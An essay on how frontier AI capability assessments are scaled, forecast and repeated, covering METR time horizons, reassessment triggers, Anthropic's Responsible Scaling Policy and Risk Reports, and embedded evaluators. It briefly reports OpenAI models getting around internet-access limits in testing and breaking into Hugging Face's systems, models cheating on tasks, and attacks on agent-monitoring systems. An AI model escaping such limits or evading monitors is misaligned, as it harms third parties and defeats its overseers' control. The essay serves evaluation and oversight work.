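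Dangerous skills could diverge in the same way, especially if someone trains a model for one of them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and biology. Such training might barely change the model's score on a general index. Time horizons have a similar limitation. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, but expects the horizons themselves to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

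The index is still useful because general ability predicts most test results fairly well. On tests with more than 40 scores, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. A large rise in the index is therefore a good reason to look for dangerous abilities, but a small rise doesn't justify skipping the search.

Ho and colleagues also point out that their method can be applied to a chosen set of tests, so a scale for one danger is possible. AISI already estimates separate time horizons for hacking. A biology scale would need results from many models on the same biology tests, and testers would have to bring out each model's full ability in the same way. If only some models refused the questions, the scale would partly measure refusals.

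### Tasks that need judgement

Developers can train models intensively on tasks that a computer can check by rewarding correct answers, so scales built from such tasks may overstate the models' abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the three measures showing faster progress were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Another test, WeirdML V2, did not show the same acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out an acceleration.

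METR saw the problem in its own work before the second suite came out. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

METR therefore gave models some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America reports that the models had to design AI evaluations and assess philosophical arguments, and that they did worse than people at assessing the arguments. It also quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who welcomed the move towards more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

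Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that models can be worse at something without improving slowly at it. Todd estimates that models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and argues that what they learn from checkable tasks carries over. But Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

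Todd and Naam could both be right about the current gap and still disagree about whether it will close. One round of judgement tasks can't settle the question. Testers would have to give the same tasks to several generations of models and have people grade the answers to the same standard each time, perhaps by mixing some old answers in with the new ones.

A scale built from checkable tasks is a better guide to a model's hacking ability than to how much it could help someone design biological weapons, because hackers get quick feedback and people designing such weapons usually don't. The scale could overestimate a model's help with biology.

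### Can models write the tests?

If models could write good tests, the supply of new tasks might keep up with improvements in the models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which suggests that models can't yet write good tests unaided, at least by the standards of an organisation that specialises in them. But this is one group's judgment of one kind of assignment, and models may do better when people give them a detailed plan.

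Language models already help with other parts of the work. METR uses them to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and several people then check those runs. AI also wrote nearly all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's data, though the ideas came from both the author and the AI.

Even a well-designed task written by an AI would have to be placed on the scale. A time horizon requires skilled people to do the task, and an index like Epoch's requires running it on models whose abilities are already known. Someone also has to check the marking, which is hardest for tasks that no existing model can do. Automating the writing would therefore remove only part of the work of making a new test.

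### Keeping a series comparable

Testers should rerun some older models whenever they change the tasks. Three or four is a sensible minimum, and their scores should be well away from the lowest and highest possible on both the old tasks and the new. Testers have to do this before the developers withdraw the models. METR ran an early version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on its new tasks just before those models became unavailable, but had to use its old testing software. Open-weight models are useful here because nobody can withdraw them, though they can't replace the strongest closed models.

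Some tasks should also stay the same from one version to the next. These anchor tasks should range in difficulty, so that a few are still informative once the easier ones are saturated. Testers should also keep them private. About 85% of the tasks in METR's suite were private in early 2026, which allowed METR to compare Opus 4.6's results with and without the public ones. When an anchor task leaks or becomes too easy, testers can replace it while the others still connect the two versions.

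Every published score needs a version number that covers the tasks, the marking, the scaffold, the token budget and the formula. If any of these changes, testers should recalculate the old results or, if they can't, disclose this on any chart that combines old and new figures. Readers can use METR's public change log to tell which of its figures date from before the March correction. METR also released the data for both versions of its suite, so outsiders can repeat the comparison.

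Human baselines are the most expensive part of a common scale to maintain. METR timed people on 6 of the 14 longest tasks in its original suite, but on only 5 of the 31 longest in its expanded one. Each attempt at a week-long task takes a week of a skilled person's time, so testers will probably have to estimate how long many of the longest tasks take. METR found that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. Readers can allow for errors of that size if testers publish which times are estimates, how many people tried each of the other tasks, and how many failed.

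## How far ahead can an assessment look?

When testers measure a model's ability and a capability threshold on the same scale, they can estimate how long developers will take to close the gap. With a safety margin, that estimate gives the assessment an expiry date. The date applies to whichever model is the developer's best at the time, because the tested model improves only through better elicitation.

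### From a margin to a date

Suppose a model has a measured time horizon of H, horizons double every T months, and later elicitation multiplies the horizon by e. After t months, the developer's best model will have a horizon of about:

eH × 2^(t/T)

The result expires when this reaches the threshold, H*. Solving for t gives:

t = T × log₂(H* / (eH))

The logarithm counts the doublings that separate the model from the threshold, and T converts them into months.

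In a made-up example, the threshold is 40 hours and the measured horizon is 8 hours, so the margin is a factor of 5, or 2.3 doublings. No policy uses this threshold. The table shows how many months the result would last at METR's original doubling time and at its November 2026 figure.

| Assumption | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation adds nothing (e = 1) | 16 | 8 |
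| Elicitation doubles the horizon (e = 2) | 9 | 5 |
| e = 2, and the true horizon was twice the measured one | 2 | 1 |

METR often finds that the choice of tasks alone can shift a horizon by a factor of two, so the last row is plausible. A result that seems valid for 16 months may hold for only about five weeks.

Better elicitation can also use up the whole margin at once. AISI's larger token budget multiplied the horizon on hacking tasks by about seven. With e = 7, the formula gives a negative number, which means an attacker with the larger budget would already be past the threshold.

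A developer can start from how long a result needs to last and calculate the margin required. For a result to last six months with e = 2 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the measured horizon must be no more than 6.3 hours, less than a sixth of the threshold. Doubling the margin adds T months, so the same margin covers less time as progress speeds up.

### A six-month forecast

METR made a forecast of this kind in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered the risks that, within six months, OpenAI's models could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or become able to get the computing power they need and keep running without human control.

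The model's horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR resampled its data many times, each time getting a plausible horizon and growth rate to project forward. It started each projection before the release date, in case OpenAI had already been using similar models internally. Its worst case for each future date was the horizon that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026. METR thought that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger, and concluded that the risk was very low if the trend held.

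A longer forecast would have been hard to defend. With a four-month doubling time, the expiry formula gives about 12 months for the central estimate to reach 20 hours, but about 7 months for the top of the interval.

METR said the forecast assumed no algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in computing. The forecast also relied on assurances from OpenAI, including one that the company had shared every elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. METR had not verified these assurances, and OpenAI had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

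METR's February 2026 estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 isn't a fair test of the forecast, because the forecast covered only OpenAI's models and METR had since changed its tasks, which tended to raise its estimates for recent models. Still, a competitor's model came close to the forecast's worst case two months early.

### Steady growth, and on which scale?

The formula assumes that T stays the same. In its March 2025 analysis, METR found that exponential growth fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates faster than an exponential. METR has seen no sign since then that growth is levelling off. But T has roughly halved, so anyone who used the original figure would have put the expiry date about twice as far away.

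Cotra gives a reason why time horizons could start to grow faster than exponentially. People can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job between several workers, but they routinely divide a year-long software project into pieces that take a few weeks. AI agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of almost any length, with some agents managing others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. If it works even partly, horizons could start to rise faster just as they near a threshold like 40 hours.

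The expiry date also depends on which tasks define the scale. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses a different set of machine-learning tasks and gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 38 hours, with a doubling time of 4.8 months. On that scale, a 40-hour threshold would be less than two weeks away. On METR's scale, where Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, it would be about six months away at the faster doubling time. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so steady growth on a chart doesn't show that capability is growing steadily.

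Developers do not define severe harm in hours, so someone has to judge how long a time horizon a model would need to cause it. METR treated its projection as an upper limit because AI agents had generally done better on its tasks than in messier settings. For example, agents that solved many hour-long coding problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI suggests there could be a 33-fold gap between projected and real horizons, which is about five doublings, or 18 months at the faster doubling time.

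A threshold based on METR's ordinary tasks could also be too high if the dangerous task is very precisely specified. Cotra points out that agents have written a C compiler and ported a large game, equally well-specified jobs that would take people weeks or months.

### Do warning signs come first?

Many dangerous abilities have no scale like the time horizon. Developers instead look for precursors, easier skills that they expect a model to gain first. They plan to stop or add safeguards when the precursors appear. The gap between the precursors and the dangerous ability is then the safety margin, which some companies called a "safety buffer" in their early policies.

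Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list seven assumptions behind this plan:

1. Testers have considered every way in which the next models could cause harm.
2. The test tasks are a good measure of the precursors.
3. No model can gain the dangerous ability without the precursors.
4. Testers fully elicit the precursors.
5. The gap is large enough, and tests frequent enough, for testers to notice the precursors in time.
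6. Testers track everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computing.
7. Forecasts based on the tests are accurate.

Barnett and Thiergart think testers could probably track what makes models more capable, if developers had to report it honestly. They accept that some abilities come in a predictable order. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. But they argue that nobody can yet rigorously show that a model must gain the simpler ability first, or that the gap between the simpler ability and the dangerous one is large enough to give warning. Forecasters could earn trust through a good track record, but a dangerous model may arrive after too few generations for them to build one.

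*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by the same two researchers, describes how warnings could fail. The gap between a precursor ability and the dangerous one may be so small that a model crosses it between two tests. The two may also appear together because they have a common cause, such as a new elicitation method. In one case the paper cites, a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's success at exploiting a type of software flaw from 5% to 71%. An improvement that large could give a model both the precursor and the dangerous ability at once.

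The argument matters most for models that might act against their developers' wishes. Thorough tests before release could still catch an unexpected ability that criminals might misuse, and the developer could then withhold the model. But a model that escapes control could do harm during training or internal use, before anyone has finished testing it. Its developer therefore has to rely on a forecast from earlier models.

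Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions, justify them, and have outside experts review the justifications. Regulators could halt development if the tests revealed too much danger or if the justifications were inadequate. Applied strictly, this rule would probably halt leading developers now, since Barnett and Thiergart think some of the assumptions can't currently be justified. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even if regulators couldn't halt development. METR did something similar in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, setting out its main assumptions beside OpenAI's assurances. If OpenAI later changed its training in a way that broke one of those assumptions, readers would know the forecast no longer applied.

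### How gaps in testing delay detection

Even if warning signs come in order, testers may notice them late. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this delay mathematically. It ranks dangers on a single scale and assigns a sensitivity to the tests at each level. In the model, testers report the highest level at which any test detects danger, so they can understate the danger but never overstate it.

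If the best AI model is at level y_t and the threshold is y*, the chance that testers have not yet noticed the crossing is:

P(unnoticed) = exp(−∫ r(y) dy), integrated from y* to y_t

Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level can show that the model has crossed the threshold. A model can pass every test below the threshold without having crossed it, and it fails every test above its own level. If the sensitivity is a constant r, the chance of missing the crossing is exp(−r(y_t − y*)), which falls exponentially as the model moves further past the threshold.

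Bova and colleagues illustrate this on a scale from 0 to 10 with a threshold at 5. They compare strong tests (r = 2) with weak ones (r = 0.5), then suppose testers have few tests for dangers above level 6, where r falls to 0.1.

| Testing | Chance of never noticing the crossing | Average delay when noticed, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Strong at every level | Almost zero | 0.5 |
| Weak at every level | Just under 10% | 1.5 |
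| Strong up to level 6, then sparse | About 10% | Just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, then sparse | About 40% | 1.27 |

The delays count only the crossings that testers eventually notice, and testers notice most of those early, so the delays don't get longer in the last two rows. The chance of missing the crossing altogether matters more than the delay.

The main result is that testers need good tests above the threshold as well as below it. When Bova and colleagues moved the threshold above the point where testing becomes sparse, the chance that testers would miss a model crossing it rose above 80%. But if testers concentrate on the most severe dangers, they have little idea how close models are to the threshold until models have already crossed it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the level of current models and tests for more severe dangers.

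None of METR's January 2026 tasks was longer than 30 hours, so they could hardly have shown whether a model had crossed a 40-hour threshold. Testers could have calculated an expiry date for an assessment, but they could not have used these tasks to check whether it was right.

Bova and colleagues chose their numbers only for illustration, so the table can't show how long real delays are. Their model also ignores false alarms and assumes that dangers fall on a single scale, which Barnett and Thiergart would dispute. The model still shows that a delay can cancel a margin. If AI models gained one level every 3.6 months, an average delay of 1.5 levels would last more than five months, which is longer than the result in the earlier example stays valid at that pace with e = 2.

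### How forecasts have fared

Some forecasts start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well training compute predicts scores on six public tests. They used results from about 7,000 models, most of them variants made by training existing models further. For each amount of compute, they estimated the score that only 2% of models should exceed, then checked whether that limit still held for models released in the following three months.

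The limit held on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, where the share of new models above it was within two percentage points of the expected 2%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models kept exceeding it, apparently because better training methods were getting more out of the same compute.

The study is good evidence that some scores are predictable a few months ahead. But it compared new models only at amounts of compute that older models had already used. Assessors usually want to know about a model that is larger than any before it or trained in a new way. If dangerous skills improve as mathematics did, forecasts based on compute alone would give dates that are too late. Hacking may improve this way, since developers can check success automatically and train models on it.

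Forecasts of the time horizon have missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress that year, which had made a horizon of 8 hours by August seem plausible. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours, nearly two doublings short. Greenblatt estimated that progress in 2025 had by then been about 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps.

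In January, Cotra made a cautious forecast of 24 hours by the end of 2026. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra's forecast allowed for faster recent growth. Cotra gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result in February, only one more doubling was needed to reach the central forecast, with ten months left in the year.

Cotra distrusted the exact figure of 12 hours, but Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once each, which was hard to reconcile with the January forecast. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of 2026.

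Most of the January error came from the growth rate. The horizon would reach about 60 hours by the end of the year if it started from Opus 4.5's 5 hours and doubled every 3.6 months. But the revised guess may prove too high. If GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks lasting about a working week, as Faisal reports, the horizon would be near the top of Cotra's January range.

A forecast can also be correct without telling forecasters much about the underlying trend. The time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell within the 95% intervals of both METR's seven-month and four-month doubling trends. METR could fairly call the model "on-trend", but the result couldn't show which trend was correct, and the two imply very different expiry dates for an assessment. Forecasts of biological risk have been tested even less. In the best-documented case, the 2025 laboratory trial, specialists greatly overestimated how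 many novices with access to models would finish.

### The case for a short forecast

A developer has to do some forecasting. Safeguards take time to build, so a developer that waits for a test to show danger may have a dangerous model before it has the safeguards. Even a developer that plans to test again in six months is assuming that nothing dangerous will happen before then.

Short forecasts are also less sensitive to a wrong growth rate. If a forecaster assumes a seven-month doubling time and the true figure is 3.6 months, the real horizon will be about 1.3 times the forecast after three months and about three times the forecast after a year. Forecasters can also soon check a short forecast against a real result and correct their assumptions before relying on them for long.

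A shorter forecast still includes any error in the starting measurement, and for Opus 4.6 that error could amount to months of progress. It also offers no protection against a sudden jump. METR warned that it could not rule out a break in the trend, and it had been making such projections for only about eight months when it published its forecast.

In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra estimated about a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Cotra still thought it was much more likely to take three or five years, but no longer knew of a reliable trend that ruled out it happening sooner.

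A forecast that a threshold is close is therefore more useful than a forecast that it is far away. If the threshold turns out to be further off than forecast, the developer has built safeguards earlier than necessary, but if it is closer, the developer may have a dangerous model and no safeguards. For the same reason, a developer should plan around the earliest plausible date, as METR did by using the top of its range. It should finish preparing by then, without assuming that the model is safe until that date.

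## When should an assessment be repeated?

A forecast can suggest a date for the next test, but the model, its tools or its safeguards may change before then. Companies and regulators therefore set reassessment triggers, which are events or dates that oblige someone to assess a model again. These are the main ones:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A new release | Every model that the public gets | Models that only the developer's staff use, and later gains by an old model |
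| A set rise in effective training compute | Large gains during training, before release | Gains from tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning |
| A fixed interval | Gradual change of any kind | A jump soon after the last test |
| Accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation | Better ways of using the same model | A sudden improvement, if the developer only counts months |
| A jump on quick tests | Unexpected gains, at little cost | Skills outside the tests, and any gain once the tests are saturated |
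| An incident | Dangers that nobody thought to test for | Dangers that have not yet caused visible harm |
| A change in access or tools | New ways to misuse the same weights | Tools that outsiders build without telling the developer |

### What each trigger depends on

A new release is the easiest trigger to apply, because everyone can see when it happens. But a model can do harm before its release. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, cites the break-in as a consequence of testing models mostly from outside the developer and shortly before release.

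A trigger based on training can prompt a reassessment earlier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to run a comprehensive assessment if effective compute had risen fourfold since the last fully assessed model. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it does as well on relevant tasks as the older one would have done with four times the training compute.

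The fourfold trigger fires more often when progress speeds up. Anthropic illustrates normal progress with a year in which training compute and efficiency each triple, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, the trigger fires every 7.6 months. If progress doubled in speed, it would fire every 3.8 months. A developer that instead tested every six months would let effective compute grow threefold between tests at the normal pace and ninefold at the doubled pace.

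Effective compute is hard to measure. Anthropic called how to measure it an open research question and warned that it might replace the measure. It also planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first stage of training, which leaves out gains from later fine-tuning and scaffolds. So it had a second trigger, six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation, counted in calendar time because it had no better measure. Six months can be far too long, since AISI gained the equivalent of about 13 months of progress on hacking tasks just by raising the token budget.

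An interval can also be too short, because a developer that tests more often may learn less from each test. Anthropic's policy originally called for tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round three days late and that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

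Developers can use quick, frequent tests to decide when a model needs a thorough assessment. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic first ran a preliminary assessment, and a model that was not "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed needed no further testing. This works only until models score near the maximum on the quick tests, because the tests can then no longer show whether a new model is more capable.

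Other developers have also specified which changes to a model already in use trigger a new assessment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting them fine-tune it or releasing its weights, if the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies. It also covers small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability.

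The July 2025 text of the EU's Code of Practice combines several triggers. Signatories agree to run quick tests at points they define themselves, for example by time, training compute or new tools. They also agree to update their report on a model if they have reason to think their case for its safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include further training, extra tools, more computation per task and serious incidents. Signatories must update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, a more capable model will be on the market within a month.

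The Code's approach is the most complete of these because it calls for an update when the developer's argument for safety fails, whatever kind of change is responsible. But it relies on developers to notice the failure.

### How an outside rating scored developers

Most companies have promised much less. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less on how often they commit to testing.

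Anthropic scored 100% because it was the only company to give both a time interval and a compute multiple. Naver, a South Korean company, scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind had aimed to test at every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Microsoft commits to testing at least every six months to find out what fine-tuning and new tools have added.

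The companies scored worse on monitoring changes outside their models, such as more skilled attackers or cheaper elicitation. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind the highest score, 50%.

These ratings cover companies' written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more or less than it has written down. They scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is, so a company gets credit for setting a definite interval of six months even if models outgrow their tests in three. Anthropic received full marks for a policy that it has since replaced.

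### From compute multiples to Risk Reports

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still the latest version in early November. It replaces the compute trigger with Risk Reports, which periodically describe the risks of all a developer's current models and are not tied to one release.

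| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When a full assessment is due | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and elicitation | Every three to six months |
| Extra assessments | When the company's Responsible Scaling Officer asks for one | When a new model is significantly more capable, or an internal one significantly riskier |
| Baseline for comparison | The last fully assessed model | Every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
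| Subject | One model's abilities | The risks of all models covered, after safeguards |

One reason for the change is that testing one model at a time was giving less clear answers. Anthropic still judged that its models were below its threshold for automating research, but found this increasingly difficult to establish with confidence. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on sabotage risk for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. METR (2026) reviewed the report for Opus 4.6 in March. At Anthropic's rate of release, writing a separate report for each model would soon have become a large and repetitive job.

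The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have obliged it to add costly safeguards or pause. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this was one of the company's own arguments for rewriting the policy. A report due on a fixed schedule doesn't depend on such an announcement.

Each Risk Report covers all the models that Anthropic offers publicly on a chosen date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic must describe the models' abilities and its safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. It must also consider whether its decision to begin using any internal model between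 reports still seems reasonable.

Between reports, Anthropic's rules require it to publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

The new system covers more than the old one. For example, a compute trigger would never have led Anthropic to recheck its safeguards. But Anthropic has given up a number that outsiders could at least ask about. It doesn't define "significantly" and decides for itself whether a model qualifies. Williams and Freund think the reports increase transparency, but note that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose. They also regret that Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause if it couldn't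 put adequate safeguards in place.

### When old results can stand in for new ones

In its Risk Reports, Anthropic plans to "analyze similar models collectively rather than individually", provided it can justify the grouping, so it doesn't assess every model from scratch. For example, the August 2026 *Risk Report* has a section of about 60 pages on misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The section focuses on Mythos 5 and a model identified only as "Model 2", and covers all the others in about a page.

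Testing only the strongest model is reasonable if the others are weaker in the relevant ways. If testers show that the strongest model can't do something dangerous, the others probably can't either. A finding that a model can do something dangerous carries over from a weaker model to a stronger one.

An assessment of one model can cover another only if the other is weaker at the dangerous task itself. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than Mythos 5 on all of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research, so a finding that Mythos 5 lacks dangerous capabilities in that field would also apply to Sonnet 5. Applying a virology result for Mythos 5 to Opus 5 would be harder to justify, because an update to the virology test reversed their ranking.

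The EU Code lets a developer rely on an earlier model's assessment if the new model is "similarly safe or safer", which requires three conditions. The new model must score no higher on suitable quick tests, apart from a negligible margin of error. It must not open up any materially different route to harm. It must also have no known difference in design, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk.

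Results can also carry over to models that don't exist yet. In a 2025 pilot, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, and that this would also hold for future models within a stated scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined that argument. Stating the scope in advance lets later readers check whether a new model falls within it.

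Findings about a model's behaviour are harder to carry over from one model to another than findings about its abilities, because a weaker model is not necessarily better behaved. In the August Risk Report, Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models as evidence that the new ones have no severe hidden misalignment, but it supports this with evidence about how it trained the new models and with direct tests of them. One limitation it lists for its argument is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

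Comparing a new model with an old one requires the old test conditions, which developers rarely publish in full. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results on AI models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where more than one organisation had reported a score, the scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. If a new model scores slightly lower than an old one did, testers can't tell whether the new model is weaker or the conditions were different, so they have to run both models again under the same conditions.

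### Many small steps

Suppose each release uses 40% more effective compute than the one before, and the developer repeats the full assessment when effective compute has grown fourfold. If it compares each model with the previous release, it finds only a 40% increase each time and never repeats the assessment. If it compares each model with the last one it fully assessed, effective compute reaches 3.8 times that model's level after four releases and 5.4 times after five, so the fifth release needs a full assessment.

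The choice of baseline therefore matters more than the exact size of the trigger. If the baseline moves with every release, small changes will eventually add up to a large one without triggering a new assessment. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy avoided this by measuring from the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. The EU Code also normally requires the earlier model to have been through the full process itself, so a developer can't normally skip that process for a model because it resembles one that also skipped it.

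Version 3.4 is weaker on this point. It requires an extra analysis only if the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, and an analysis in a system card counts. Anthropic publishes a system card with each release, so the baseline can rise each time. A series of modest improvements might therefore never require an extra analysis, even if the total improvement were large.

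Even if no release counts as significant, Anthropic must assess all its public models again within six months for its regular reports. But it averaged 71 days between versions of Opus alone, so two or three new versions could appear between reports.

Measurement error makes small steps harder to notice. The top score on Epoch AI's capability index rises by about two points in the average interval between OpenAI's releases, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. A developer could truthfully report that each of seven successive releases was no better than the one before, within the margin of error. Together, the seven would still raise the top score by about 14 points, more than two-thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. To detect this cumulative gain, testers need to include an older model in each comparison.

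### One cycle: July to November 2026

A report published on schedule can still rest on weak evidence. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models automating research and so causing a catastrophe. The argument rested partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed that section and criticised the survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

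METR accepted the report's conclusion in May because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR had run its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a whole field of research. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. An assessment can become better supported over time, but only after people have been exposed to the risk.

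METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it. This became the main point of dispute over the next report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 15 | Date of the models that METR's later review discusses |
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes its second Risk Report |
| September 1 | Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 appears |
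| October 20 | METR publishes a review of the section on misalignment |
| November 5 | METR publishes a review of the section on automated research, and its own assessment of how fast research at Anthropic is accelerating |
| Later in November | Anthropic announces Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings in August, though neither went above "low", according to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low". The rating for known chemical and biological weapons also rose, and Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the filters that screen for dangerous requests. No test of a model's abilities would have found that gap, but the periodic report gave Anthropic an occasion to correct a rating that had been wrong for months.

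The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its best tests had become saturated. By Anthropic's definition, its models would cross the threshold if they could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if the company observed or expected AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause. The earlier rate is the fastest progress sustained over at least three model generations from before AI contributed much to the research.

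The second condition can be met long before the first, so it can serve as an early warning. According to *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic showed in August that its models' abilities were growing faster than a straight-line trend, but not yet at double the old rate.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

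These two findings are compatible. An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so that the developer has time to act. Its value depends on how early it comes. METR published its view 113 days after July 15, which is about how long the time horizon takes to double at the 3.6-month doubling time. By then Anthropic had released a more capable model.

METR's separate assessment of the acceleration covers the period up to October. Mowshowitz reports its central estimate that progress was about 1.9 times as fast as before. The margin of error extends well above and below the doubling in Anthropic's definition, so the estimate can't settle whether the models had crossed the threshold, though it makes a crossing hard to rule out.

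Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the unredacted findings. Anthropic wrote in documents for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The estimate depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding the internal models makes a continuing acceleration much clearer. A reassessment trigger tied to public releases would therefore have missed much of the evidence.

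The disagreement can affect whether an outside review is compulsory. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it concludes that the model has crossed this threshold. It must then get an outside review if it has also cut so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions. Because Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been crossed, reaching that conclusion late would also delay the review most likely to correct the mistake. METR's reviews went ahead because Anthropic agreed to them.

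### Evaluators inside the company

In each of these cases, someone outside the company learned about a change months after it happened. METR (2025) had already proposed, in a progress report, periodic assessments of whole companies instead of single models, and planned to combine them into a public account of the risk from the industry.

Charnock and colleagues propose going further by stationing independent evaluators inside the companies. The evaluators would have roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees who do similar work. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. The assessment would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes.

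If evaluators are always present at the developer, they don't have to wait for a trigger to repeat an assessment. They could notice when staff start using a more capable internal model, and check whether an earlier fix still works. If an incident occurred, they would already know the systems and have permission to examine them. They could also follow up unexpected findings, which is difficult for evaluators who have only a list of planned tests and access to the finished model.

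METR tried this first, in March 2026. A staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

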